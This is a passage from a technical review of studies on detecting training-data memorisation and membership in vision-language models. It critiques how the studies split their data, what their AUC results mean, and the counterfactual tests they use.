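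The results on other models don't establish whether the signal is memory or a difference between datasets. The AUC was 0.773 for MiniGPT-4, 0.736 for GPT-4 and 0.738 for Claude 3 Haiku. One would expect similar results across such different models if the two sets of images themselves differed. The developers' cut-off dates for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku rule out training on the 2024 photographs, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that the COCO photographs were in the training data.

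Better evidence is that a related measure failed on Hu and colleagues' matched split. The two measures aren't identical, so this doesn't strictly refute the result, but most of the 0.821 would probably disappear on a matched split.

The method's suggested threshold is also a poor basis for accusing anyone. It is the average score of known non-members, so roughly half of all non-members will exceed it. On LLaVA-1.5, it flagged 90 per cent of members and 51 per cent of non-members.

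In *DistractMIA*, Tang, Zhu and Yang (2026) add a distracting object to the image and measure how much the model's descriptions change. They expect descriptions of images the model trained on to stay closer to the original picture. For groups of ten images from the Flickr set, the average AUC over three models was 0.916, against 0.556 for the best earlier method that uses only the model's replies. Comparing each image with its own altered version controls for some differences between photographs, but descriptions of a picture with one large, clear subject may still change less than those of a cluttered one, whether or not the model trained on it.

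Pooling images makes this problem worse, because averaging makes any consistent difference between two groups easier to detect. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, the AUC of plain perplexity on LLaVA-1.5 rose from 0.637 for one image to 0.898 for ten and 0.968 for thirty. On the matched COCO split, the same model's perplexity AUC had reached at most 0.537.

### Why some tests succeed on matched data

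Even with VL-MIA set aside, studies with sound splits disagree. The next table orders their results by AUC. The results come from Miyamoto and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and the PC-MMIA study by Zheng and colleagues.

| Model and data | Epochs | Text that the test uses | Items per decision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-style model, instruction images | probably 1 | own description | 1 | 0.48 to 0.53 |
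| Four model families, COCO | mostly 1 | own description | 1 | 0.50 to 0.57 |
| LLaVA, instruction triples | 3 | reply compared with reference answer | 1 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-1.5, charts and documents | 10 | own description | 1 | 0.61 to 0.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5, added captions | probably 1 | loss on reference answer | 1 | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| LLaVA-1.5, charts and documents | 3 | token probabilities of reference description | 1 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
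| LLaVA, reasoning questions | 3 | reply compared with reference answer | 100 | 0.98 |

Hu and colleagues' single-item result is almost the same as Zhu and colleagues' best COCO result, although the first paper reports success and the second is mostly pessimistic. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the number of items per decision, and most of the rest from the number of exposures and access to the reference answer.

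In the chart and document rows, the reference answer seems to matter more than a few extra epochs. But a good AUC doesn't guarantee confident identifications. When Zhu and colleagues scored the reference descriptions of charts after three epochs, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of non-members correctly flagged only 8 to 14 per cent of members. For documents, it correctly flagged 19 to 27 per cent.

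An auditor who owns a licensed question set has the exact text of the reference answers. A photographer usually doesn't, even with the caption from the original web page, because developers now rewrite captions. According to Zhu and colleagues, other models generated 99.8 per cent of the high-quality knowledge data for LLaVA-OneVision, and Molmo's captions come from people describing images aloud.

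Zhu and colleagues also tested sets of up to 100 images on LLaVA-OneVision, averaging the scores within each set. They report that AUCs rose markedly, even where the AUC for single images was barely above chance. If single images have an AUC of 0.535, the formula for independent scores gives an AUC of about 0.81 for sets of 100.

But their sets draw repeatedly on the same few hundred images, and the MiniGPT-4 results from Hu and colleagues have the same weakness. If two pools of 300 images differ by one standard error by chance, the single-image AUC is 0.524, and sets of 100 drawn from those pools would have an AUC of about 0.73 even without memorisation. A matched split removes only systematic differences between the groups, so chance differences like this can remain.

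### Splitting by image or by answer

The studies also differ in what they hold out. Zhu and colleagues and Miyamoto and colleagues split the data by image, so the model should never have trained on a non-member's photograph. Hu and colleagues appear to split it by triple, and LLaVA's triples often share photographs, so the model may have trained on a non-member's photograph as part of another triple.

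Suppose a photograph has three triples, as the car park photograph may, and a random 80 per cent of all triples go into training. If one is a non-member, the chance that the other two are also non-members is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. In the other 96 per cent of cases, the model trained on the photograph with at least one other question and answer.

That split does not test whether a model used a picture, which is what a photographer would want to know, but it is useful for studying response preference. The model's familiarity with the photograph is similar on both sides, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from training on the particular answer. The positive results from Hu and colleagues are therefore compatible with the null results on images, because a model could favour the wording of an answer it trained on even if its new description of the photograph gives little evidence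 that it trained on the image.

### What a null result leaves open

A model may have memorised training data even when a test fails to detect membership. In the fine-tuning experiment by Zhu and colleagues, using the reference descriptions revealed memorisation that scores based on the model's own descriptions had missed. The published attacks also failed on the CLIP model trained with 400 million pairs, but Gomez found a small, statistically clear signal (an AUC of 0.534) using the loss and its gradient.

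Averages can also hide a few strongly memorised items. Suppose a model has memorised 10 of 1,000 members so well that they score above every non-member, and has retained nothing about the other 990. The AUC would be 0.505, well within chance variation. At a threshold that flags 5 per cent of non-members, the test would flag about 6 per cent of members, which is within the range of 2.0 to 6.8 per cent published for OpenLVLM-MIA's instruction-tuning stage. The benchmark could therefore show no visible effect even if those ten people's photographs were fully exposed.

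## Whether the memory is tied to the image, the question or the text

A model that prefers the reference answer about the car park may be responding to the photograph, the request for a description, the answer's opening words, or only the combination of all three. An auditor can test this by changing one input at a time. But this also affects models that have memorised nothing, since any model will describe the car park badly if given a black square instead of the photograph. The auditor therefore needs the counterfactual comparison again, measured here as the gain in the answer's log probability from training on the item.

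If the gain is 8 nats with the original photograph and 6 nats with a photograph of a beach, the question and the text alone account for three quarters of it.

| Change | If the gain survives | If the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or swap the image | The question and text are enough | The preference depends on the image |
| Blur the image or add noise | The general content of the image is enough | The preference depends on fine detail, or the model can't make out the picture |
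| Rephrase the question | The exact wording of the question doesn't matter | The preference depends on that wording |
| Supply the answer's first words with another image and question | The text can trigger its own continuation | The opening words aren't enough by themselves |

### Answers the model can no longer read

Most reference answers are visible in the image, so a correct reply is poor evidence of memory. In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto and colleagues therefore covered every occurrence of the answer with a white box and asked the training question again. They tested three document-reading models, Donut, Pix2Struct and PaLI-3, fine-tuned on the roughly 40,000 training samples of DocVQA. These models specialise in one task, unlike general instruction-tuned models.

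A model might still work out a covered answer from the rest of the page. The researchers therefore trained a copy of each model without the 4,654 items they were testing, and counted an answer as memorised only if the original model gave it and the copy didn't. At its highest image resolution, Donut gave 63 memorised answers, or 1.4 per cent, and Pix2Struct gave about 94, or 2 per cent. Some were names or ticket numbers that occurred only once in the training data. As a check, the researchers trained 50 models on random selections of the data, with each item included for 25 of them. For most of the memorised answers, only models trained on the item could produce them.

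As the resolution of its training pages fell, the number of answers Donut memorised rose from 63 to 109, 168 and finally 756. This fits the result for emails containing secret codes, where text models that could copy a code from the prompt didn't learn to recall it. A model that can't read the answer has to lower its loss in some other way, such as by memorising it.

The next table gives the number of memorised answers after different changes to the input.

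| Image | Question | Donut | Pix2Struct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page with the answer covered | original | 63 | about 94 |
| Page with the answer covered | paraphrased | 38 | 40 |
| Page with all its text removed | original | 26 | 27 |
| A different document | original | 4 | 21 |
| Plain black, white or grey | original | 0 | 0 |
| Page with the answer covered | unrelated | 0 | 0 |

(The paraphrase figures come from the paper's tests of possible defences, where the Pix2Struct figure is for the smaller of two versions.)

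Most of these memorised answers seem to depend on both the page and the question. A few still appear with a different document, so the question is sometimes enough. None appear with a plain image, and Pinto and colleagues think this may be because such an image is too unlike the training data. Swapping in another ordinary image is therefore a better test than removing the image.

They conclude that the question matters more than the image, partly because more answers survived small rotations, shifts and changes in brightness than survived paraphrasing. But the changes to the images and the questions aren't equally large. Rotating a page by five degrees leaves almost everything in place, whereas one of the paraphrases replaced "address" with "street name and city". The zero for unrelated questions is also weak evidence, because we wouldn't expect a model that has memorised a name from a page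 to give that name when asked for a date.

The question's exact wording seems to matter. Adding six random digits to the end of the question left Donut with 26 memorised answers, fewer than paraphrasing did, even though the digits don't change the question's meaning. Some of that drop must come from general disruption, because the digits also lowered Donut's score on ordinary questions by 12.5 points.

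Pinto and colleagues found a much better defence, which was to add copies of the training pages with the answer covered and "ANSWER NOT PRESENT" as the target. This left two memorised answers in Donut and none in the other models, and slightly improved ordinary accuracy. The models learned to check whether the answer was on the page before giving it, but they might still hold the memory in a form that these questions don't reveal.

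### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, both with about 7 billion parameters, on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about photographs. They then used an image generator to edit the photographs to make a different answer correct, for example by changing a speed limit from 35 to 45 while keeping the layout of the scene. Of the 765 edited items, 440 had a clear new answer.

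The table shows the percentage-point change in LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on those 440 items after three epochs of training. For the last row, the model was trained on reworded questions and tested on the original wording.

| Test | Standard tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Original image and question | +18.6 | +27.5 |
| Image removed | +10.2 | +13.6 |
| Edited image with a new correct answer | −4.5 | −11.6 |
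| Question worded differently from training | +11.6 | +7.0 |

About half of the improvement remains without the image, so the model must have learned a good deal from the text alone. Some of this may be general knowledge of the benchmark, such as which options tend to be correct. Testing the model on unseen questions from the same benchmark would have helped to separate this knowledge from memory of individual items.

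LLaVA did worse on the edited pictures than it had before training. This would happen if it recognised the scene and the question and gave the old answer, regardless of what the sign now said. Accuracy alone doesn't establish that the wrong answers were the old ones, but the generated images probably didn't cause the drop. In a separate test with pairs of real photographs, LLaVA scored 66 per cent on both sets before training. After LoRA training on one photograph from each pair, it scored 91 per cent on those photographs and 57 per cent on their partners.

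The effect of rewording varied widely. LLaVA kept about three fifths of its improvement with standard tuning but only a quarter with LoRA. Qwen2-VL, with only its language model trained, did slightly better after training on reworded questions (89.5 per cent) than after training on the originals (85.2). The learning rates differed between methods, so these results don't establish that LoRA itself ties memory more closely to wording.

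Multiple-choice answers cannot reveal a response preference. Park and colleagues also trained LLaVA to write descriptions of 500 images, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each description was closer to the correct caption or to the caption of a slightly altered version of the image. After three epochs of standard tuning, accuracy rose by 17.7 points on the training images and by 9.0 points on the altered versions, so about half of the improvement carried over to images the model had not trained on. GPT-4o compared content, so the test could have missed a preference for the wording of a training caption.

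The signal nearly disappears when the model sees the test items only once in a large dataset. Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction samples and trained for one epoch. Accuracy on the original items was 51.8 per cent, compared with 52.1 per cent when RealWorldQA was left out of training. The model scored 1.8 points lower on the edited images than on the originals, which they count as successful detection. With 440 questions, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

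### The opening words of the answer

Text models reproduce more of a passage when the prompt contains more of its opening words. Park and colleagues tried similar completion tests on their trained models, but the results either hardly changed or moved in the opposite direction to what memorisation would produce. When they hid the answer options and asked LLaVA to reproduce them, it scored 25.7 per cent before training and 26.8 per cent after three epochs.

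This is unsurprising, because LLaVA's training loss leaves out the question and options. A model's failure to complete them is weak evidence about whether it can complete a reference answer from its opening words.

For the car park, a suitable test would give the model the text "The image is an underground parking area" twice, once with the correct photograph and once with a photograph of a beach. If training on the item raises the probability of the remaining words equally in both cases, the opening text is triggering the rest.

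This possibility may also partly explain why membership tests work better when they supply the reference answer than when they use the model's own description. Some of that advantage may come from memory of the text, with little contribution from the photograph.

### The same scores with and without the image

In *Lost in Modality*, Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2025) applied six text-based membership scores to two DeepSeek-VL and two InternVL models. They gave each model the question and answer options, first without the image and then with it. The members came from the training portion of ScienceQA, a set of science questions that the models' developers report using. The non-members came either from ScienceQA's test portion or from AI2D, a set of questions about scientific diagrams. The table gives some of the AUCs.

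| Model and score | ScienceQA, text only | ScienceQA, with image | AI2D, text only | AI2D, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL, loss | 0.475 | 0.487 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DeepSeek-VL, Min-K% | 0.482 | 0.502 | 0.715 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, loss relative to a reference model | 0.502 | 0.493 | 0.322 | 0.559 |
| InternVL-1.5, Min-K% | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.286 |
| InternVL-2.5, loss | 0.516 | 0.507 | 0.674 | 0.593 |

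Tong and colleagues report a slight advantage from images within ScienceQA. Averaged over all 24 combinations of model and score, the AUC was 0.496 without images and 0.499 with them. Images raised it in 8 of 12 cases for the DeepSeek models but only 3 of 12 for the InternVL models. Differences this small look like noise. Both averages are also close to 0.5, the level expected by chance, so the test did not detect memorisation and can't show what any memory is tied to.

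With AI2D, adding images usually lowered the AUC, and Tong and colleagues argue that the images mask the membership signal. A difference between the two datasets is a more likely explanation. AI2D's diagrams are simple, and their labels probably often match words in the questions and options. Adding the diagram would then make the non-members' text easier to predict, so they would look more like members. Masking also doesn't explain InternVL-1.5's Min-K% result, where the text alone showed no difference between the groups but adding the image produced one in the wrong direction.

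Tong and colleagues suggest that the null result within ScienceQA may also be due to some of its test questions leaking into the training data. The choice of text may matter too. If these models' instruction tuning also left questions and options out of the loss, the scores tested for memory of words that the models were never trained to predict.

### Corrupting the image

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a model is less sensitive to damage in images it trained on. Their method, ICIMIA, blurs an image and compares the vectors that LLaVA-1.5 computes for the original and the blurred copy. If e and e′ are the vectors for one of N patches, taken after the projector, the score is

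s = (1/N) Σᵢ cosine(eᵢ, eᵢ′)

A high score means the blur changed little, which the method treats as a sign of membership. The AUC was 0.881 for the 7-billion-parameter model with a slight blur, and 0.682 with heavy JPEG compression. An auditor without access to the vectors can instead compare the model's descriptions of the two images, which gave an AUC of 0.652.

Both results come from VL-MIA's Flickr set, where the two groups aren't matched and a blind classifier had already separated them almost perfectly. For instance, if the newer photographs contain more fine detail, a slight blur would change them more than the older ones, whatever the model was trained on.

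Wu and colleagues also calculated the score from the output of the frozen CLIP encoder, before the projector, and the AUC was 0.885. The signal therefore almost certainly comes from CLIP's earlier training, as the researchers suggest, or from the photographs themselves, rather than from LLaVA's own training. The method also fails on VL-MIA's DALL-E set, because many of the generated images withstand corruption better than the real ones.

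The corruption test does no better than guessing when members and non-members come from the same dataset. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, tried a version of it on five such splits and got AUCs between 0.483 and 0.518. For one split, they tuned Qwen2-VL for five epochs on 1,000 fashion photographs with descriptions. Plain loss identified the members with an AUC of 0.909, so the model had clearly retained something about them, but the corruption test scored 0.500.

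PC-MMIA, the method that adds noise to the image, is based on the opposite assumption, that memorised words are more sensitive to changes in the image. Both assumptions could be true, because the vectors for an image might stay stable while the probability of its reference answer falls. But only PC-MMIA has positive results on a matched split, so the better evidence suggests that some memorised wording depends on the exact image.

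### Private details that have nothing to do with the question

So far, the tested information has been part of the answer. In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model also retains details that the answer never uses. They added watermarks such as "username: Carlos Diaz, user id: 5374982160" to images from five question-answering datasets, where the questions and answers had nothing to do with the watermarks. They then tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL with LoRA for one epoch, with watermarks on none, half or all of the images.

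Over a whole dataset, a random watermark doesn't help predict the answers. But in a small batch, one name might happen to appear only on images whose answer is "yes", and the update could link the name to that answer. Such coincidences weaken as the batch grows. To look for this effect, Ju and colleagues computed the gradient for the same batch with and without watermarks and measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients (1 means the same direction). These are the results for Qwen-VL.

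| Dataset | 1 image per batch | 4 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.920 | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| GQA | 0.914 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| OCR-VQA | 0.888 | 0.934 | 0.951 |
| TextVQA | 0.784 | 0.811 | 0.846 |
| VisualGenome | 0.890 | 0.920 | 0.922 |

Watermarks change the gradient more in small batches, as the explanation predicts. But flipping or rotating the images changed it even more, so a change in the gradient doesn't by itself show that the model has memorised something. The researchers didn't train complete models with different batch sizes and compare what they retained, so the advice to use larger batches for privacy is plausible but untested.

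Changing the text had a much larger effect than changing the image. When GPT-4 rephrased the text of the COCO samples, the similarity between updates fell to 0.49 for Qwen-VL and 0.05 for LLaVA. If GPT-4 rephrased the answers as well as the questions, LLaVA's updates for two wordings of the same content were almost unrelated, which would lead it to prefer one wording.

To look for traces inside the tuned models, Ju and colleagues prepared two sets of five watermarks and used only one set in training. They printed usernames from both sets on new images and trained a linear probe on each layer's vectors to tell the sets apart. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the final layer of Qwen-VL, tuned on VisualGenome.

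| Question to the model | Before tuning | Half the images watermarked | All images watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the username? | 85.5% | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| What is the user id? | 82.0% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

The probe does well even before tuning because it trains on labelled examples and has only ten names to learn. Tuning on the watermarks added between 6 and 9 points. Some of that gain could come from the model getting better at reading printed usernames in general. Applying the same probe to a model tuned on a third set of names would show how much.

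Ju and colleagues also conclude that the model linked each username to its number, because the results in the second row improved although the test images showed no number. That doesn't follow, since the probe can identify which set a picture belongs to from the username alone. When they asked the model for the number directly, it never gave the right one.

An internal trace can therefore exist without appearing in the model's answers. The study of invented people found the same for the favourite numbers printed on their pictures. Neither result is much evidence about a detail that occurs only once. Half the training images carry one of five watermarks, so each watermark appears on about a tenth of all training images.

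### Whether the model learns the pairing itself

A model could be familiar with a photograph and with a caption without having stored any link between them. Zhu and colleagues (not the team that built the matched COCO split) claim that their method, GradAudit, detects the link. It computes the gradient of the loss for an image and its text, splits that gradient into the rows and columns of the model's weight matrices, and keeps only the pieces that distinguish known members from known non-members. An item gets a high score if these pieces point in much the same direction as the average for known members.

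An auditor using GradAudit needs the model's parameters and a few hundred items of known status. On the fashion photographs, GradAudit's AUC was 0.927, only slightly above the 0.909 from plain loss. The gap was much larger on a set of medical images, where GradAudit's AUC was 0.801 and plain loss reached 0.528.

For the pairing test, the researchers compared three groups of image-caption pairs using BLIP-ITM, which judges whether an image and a caption match but doesn't write answers.

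| Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| Training pairs and shuffled training pairs | 0.855 |
| Unseen pairs and shuffled training pairs | 0.610 |

The model has trained on both the image and the caption in a shuffled pair, but not on the two together. The 0.855 figure therefore can't come from familiarity with the image or the caption alone. But it could come from the mismatch, because a caption about a giraffe is wrong for a photograph of a ship whether or not the model has trained on either.

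The 0.610 seems to count against this objection, though not conclusively. A score that mainly detected mismatches should have better separated unseen pairs, which match, from shuffled pairs, which don't. But shuffled pairs also contain familiar images and captions, which could raise their scores and offset part of the mismatch effect. A cleaner control would compare correct and shuffled pairs made only from unseen images and captions. To test for a response preference, researchers could compare each training image's original caption with another true caption that the model never trained on, so that both captions match the image.

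The same weakness affects the paper's most striking result, GradAudit's estimate that Qwen2-VL had trained on 88 per cent of 810 captioned frames from Studio Ghibli films. The estimate compares each frame's score when paired with its own caption to its score when paired with a random one. A model that can recognise a wrong caption could therefore produce a high estimate for films it never trained on, and the set included no frames confirmed to be absent from the training data, so it offered no check on this.

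GradAudit provides some evidence that the trace an image leaves in the gradients doesn't depend on identical pixels. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL on blurred, noisy or compressed fashion photographs and audited it with the originals, the AUC fell only from 0.850 to between 0.831 and 0.837. Changing the prompt for LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, also made almost no difference, but its members and non-members came from different datasets, so a stable difference between the datasets could explain that result.

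### Which component stores the pairing

Training only the language model is enough to produce the behaviour that Park and colleagues measured. The table gives accuracy on RealWorldQA after three epochs for each combination of parts they trained.

| Parts trained | LLaVA-1.5, original images | LLaVA-1.5, edited images | Qwen2-VL, original images | Qwen2-VL, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 56.4% | 70.5% | 71.4% |
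| Language model | 70.9% | 47.1% | 85.2% | 46.6% |
| Language model and projector | 70.7% | 51.8% | 93.2% | 47.5% |
| All parts | 70.2% | 52.1% | 87.5% | 40.5% |

Training LLaVA's projector and encoder along with its language model didn't raise accuracy on the original items. The language model can evidently learn to link an image to an answer while the parts that process the image stay fixed. Those parts may also store something when they are trained. Park and colleagues gave the projector a lower learning rate in at least some runs, and these comparisons don't include a model that trained only the projector or only the encoder. In earlier tests, MiniGPT-4, which trains only its projector, showed signs of membership that were weaker and less reliable than LLaVA's.

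The evidence about layers is harder to reconcile. In the watermark experiments, the probes improved most in the middle and upper layers of Qwen-VL. GradAudit worked best on BLIP-ITM when it used gradients from only the last three layers (AUC 0.914, compared with 0.888 with nine). In text models, memorised passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a probe detects where information is readable, and an early layer may store information that becomes readable only in later layers.

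Researchers could test this more directly by switching off the corrections LoRA learned, one component or layer at a time, and measuring the probability of the reference answer. They would also need to measure the probability of an equally good rewording, since switching off a correction may make every description of the car park less likely.

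## How to tell memorisation from generalisation

A peaked distribution alone is not evidence of memorisation. The image may allow only one sensible answer, or instruction tuning may have narrowed the model's wording for every image, including ones it never trained on. A test for memorisation has to control for both effects, so it needs a comparison with items or models unaffected by training on the item being tested.

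### Narrowing that affects every answer

The GEM loss experiments described earlier give an example of general narrowing. Ordinary tuning left the model's predictions much more peaked than GEM did, even on held-out examples, which the model can't have memorised.

Later stages of training can narrow the output further. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made text models' outputs much less diverse than supervised tuning did, although it also helped the models handle new kinds of input. Someone who measured only entropy might conclude that the RLHF models had memorised more, when their answers had only become less varied in general.

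### Subtracting the general change

Researchers can isolate memory by measuring how much a score changes on items the model trained on, and subtracting the change on matched items they left out:

memory effect = (after − before, trained items) − (after − before, left-out items)

The score can be the log probability of the reference answer. The table shows this for the car-park description, using invented numbers in nats. It also includes a faithful rewording of each answer, and the model never trained on these rewordings.

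| Text scored | Before tuning | After tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park, reference answer | −60 | −40 | +20 |
| Car park, rewording | −64 | −47 | +17 |
| Left-out items, reference answers (average) | −62 | −46 | +16 |
| Left-out items, rewordings (average) | −66 | −51 | +15 |

Tuning raised the log probability of the car-park answer by 20 nats and that of the left-out answers by 16. The 16-nat rise, which multiplies a probability by almost nine million, comes from better general skill and from learning GPT-4's house style. Memorisation accounts for the remaining 4 nats, a factor of about 55.

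The car-park rewording gained 2 nats more than the left-out rewordings did, so the model has learned something about the content of this answer that helps with any wording of it. The other 2 nats are specific to the reference wording. They are the response preference that training on this item created, and they make the reference wording about seven times as likely, relative to the rewording, as it would otherwise be.

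This estimate is very noisy for a single item. If the changes on left-out items have a standard deviation of 5 nats, a surplus of 4 could easily be chance. With 100 trained and 100 left-out items, the standard error falls to about 0.7 nats, and an average surplus of 4 would be hard to attribute to chance. The left-out items also have to come from a matched split.

The size of a gain also depends on the scale. A probability that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and one that rises from 0.4 to 0.8 both gain 0.69 nats, but the gains are 10 and 40 percentage points. Trained and left-out items should therefore start from similar probabilities. If the model already gives an answer a probability of 0.99, the score can hardly rise, so the test can't detect memorisation of that answer.

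### Why accuracy can require memorisation

An average can hide a few strongly memorised items, so it helps to estimate the effect item by item. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) did this in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* by training many text models on random subsets of the data, so that each text was in the training set of some models and not others. They could then calculate each text's counterfactual memorisation, which is how much better, on average, models perform on the text if they were trained on it.

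Vitaly Feldman had proposed a similar definition for models that assign labels, and used it to argue that memorisation and generalisation aren't opposites. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition: a model has memorised an example if it labels it correctly after training on it, but wouldn't have after training only on the rest of the data.

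Feldman's argument concerns rare examples. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of road sign, each of which appears in one photograph in 100,000, so that together they make up 1 per cent of all photographs. In a random training set of 100,000 photographs, about 37 per cent of these kinds will appear exactly once. The model can't tell whether a lone example is a rare sign or a labelling mistake, but fitting it anyway lets the model recognise the next sign of that kind. Ignoring all lone examples lowers its accuracy on new photographs by about 0.37 percentage points, because it gets those signs wrong. A model that fits lone examples will also have to fit some labelling mistakes.

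*Captured by Captions*, a study of memorisation in CLIP, reports evidence for this mixture. The researchers ranked training pairs by how strongly CLIP had memorised them, removed the top ones and retrained the model. Removing up to 100 of the most memorised COCO pairs gave much higher accuracy on a separate image-recognition task than removing pairs at random, but removing 800 gave lower accuracy than random removal. The likely reason is that wrong captions rank highest, followed by unusual but correct examples that the model needs. As a check, the researchers gave false labels to 200 training images for an ordinary image classifier, and accuracy peaked after they removed roughly the 200 most memorised images.

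Feldman's argument applies much better to the content of an answer than to its wording. If the car-park description named an unusual make of vehicle, fitting that description could help the model recognise the make elsewhere. Learning to write "is" rather than "shows" about this one photograph doesn't help with any other. So a response preference is a kind of memorisation that accuracy probably doesn't require, though the updates that teach the content will usually strengthen the wording too.

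### Predicting what lies outside the crop

Several studies named after déjà vu use a second model, trained on other data, to measure what general knowledge can explain. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to image models that learn without labels. They divided ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into three separate sets. They trained a target model on the first and a reference model on the second, and kept the third as a public set.

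They then cropped each of the target model's training photographs to leave only background, such as the water beside a black swan. The target model turned the crop into a vector, and the researchers found the public images with the most similar vectors. If most of those images showed black swans, the vector evidently carried information about the cropped-out bird.

Water often surrounds water birds, so a model could guess the label from correlation alone. If the reference model, which never trained on the photograph, also leads to black swans, correlation is enough to explain the guess. Meehan and colleagues therefore counted a photograph as memorised when only the target model led to the right label. After 1,000 epochs, this happened for more than 15 per cent of the photographs. For under 5 per cent, only the reference model led to the right label, which shows how often chance alone produces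 a mismatch. They subtracted this figure and concluded that the model had memorised at least 10 per cent of its training set.

They also calculated a déjà vu score, the gap between the two models' accuracy on the 20 per cent of photographs where each was most confident. It rose from under 10 per cent after 250 epochs to over 30 per cent after 1,000. A standard check for overfitting, which compares accuracy on training and test images, hardly changed after epoch 250, so it missed most of the growth in memorisation.

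Meehan and colleagues found that the score barely changed between 100,000 and 500,000 training images. Differences in setup may explain the apparent conflict with the CLIP experiments, where the membership signal vanished as the dataset grew. The CLIP experiments covered a hundredfold range of dataset sizes with 32 exposures per pair, while Meehan and colleagues covered a fivefold range with 1,000 exposures per image. Instruction tuning normally involves one to three exposures, far fewer than either study used.

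### From captions to objects

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, so it needs a different test. In *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) trained two CLIP models, a target and a reference, on separate sets of image-caption pairs. For each caption in the target model's training set, they found the public images that each model placed closest to it, and used an object detector to list what those images contained. For example, a caption might mention only a kitchen when the original photograph also shows a clock and a fruit bowl. If those objects appear more often in the target model's images than in the reference model's, the target model has kept details that the caption doesn't give.

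The main score is the share of training pairs on which the target model does better, minus the share on which the reference model does better. With no memorisation the two models are interchangeable and the score is about zero. For models trained on 10 million pairs for 200 epochs, it was 9.1 per cent for precision (the share of retrieved objects that were in the photograph) and 9.2 per cent for recall (the share of the photograph's objects that were retrieved). The score fell as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs, but on the few most exposed pairs the gap in precision between the two models could exceed 0.3.

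These tests detect memory of image content in the counterfactual sense. They can't detect a response preference, because CLIP doesn't write answers. Its memory has to be inferred from distances between vectors. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes as an open question how to use the text that models like LLaVA write to expose what they remember about a training image. Tests that supply the reference answer have since made some progress on this question.

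The design itself would be easy to apply to LLaVA. Researchers could train two LLaVA models on separate random halves of the instruction data and compare the probabilities they assign to each reference answer. Both models would learn GPT-4's style, so the comparison would cancel out its effect.

Training a second model is expensive, and for most released models only the developer could do it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues therefore replaced the reference model with substitutes that need less compute. For image models, they trained an ordinary classifier to guess the missing object directly from the background. For CLIP, they used an existing text-similarity model. The average results were close to those from two full models, and the method let them test released models for the first time. These had memorised a smaller share of their data than similar models trained on subsets, which fits other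 evidence that larger datasets weaken memorisation.

A substitute that takes less compute to train than a full reference model has to predict about as well as the full model would. If it predicts worse, the test will count ordinary skill as memorisation. This would be a serious risk for LLaVA, because a reference model that had never trained on GPT-4's descriptions would give them lower probabilities, and the test would count LLaVA's familiarity with GPT-4's general style as memorisation of individual items.

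### What it costs to vary the captions

Jayaraman and colleagues tested ways to reduce memorisation and found that hiding random words in the captions worked best. *Captured by Captions* also found that changing the text helped, but the two studies disagree about how this affects the model's performance.

| Study | Change during training | Memorisation score | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
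| Jayaraman and colleagues | hide 30% of caption tokens | 9.1% → 3.4% | 25.2% → 24.1% |
| *Captured by Captions* | five captions per image, used equally | 0.438 → 0.423 | 63.1% → 64.9% |
| *Captured by Captions* | add moderate noise to caption vectors | 0.438 → 0.417 | 63.1% → 65.3% |

(The two accuracy columns aren't comparable. Jayaraman and colleagues used CLIP without further training, while the other study trained a classifier on top of it.)

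The score in *Captured by Captions* is called CLIPMem. It measures how well a model matches an image with its own caption, compared with unrelated captions and images:

alignment = similarity(image, caption) − average similarity(image, other captions) − average similarity(other images, caption)

CLIPMem is an image-caption pair's alignment in a model trained with the pair minus its alignment in a model trained without it. To reduce computation, the researchers tested 5,000 pairs together using only two models. When they shuffled the captions of 500 of these pairs, the shuffled pairs scored 0.586 on average, compared with 0.440 for the others. The higher score makes sense because a model can't work out a wrong caption from general knowledge and has to store it. One of the most memorised captions in the study was "I am unable to see an image above".

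Comparisons between different training runs are less reliable. The researchers divide each score by the range between the highest and lowest scores in the same dataset. If every difference between the two models shrank to a tenth of its size, the range would shrink equally and the average CLIPMem wouldn't change. This probably explains why a model that saw 7 million pairs once each scored 0.425, nearly as high as one that saw 70,000 pairs 100 times each. The similar scores don't show that one exposure causes almost as much memorisation as a hundred. The fall from 0.438 to 0.423 is equally hard to interpret, since a change in the most extreme pairs could have caused it.

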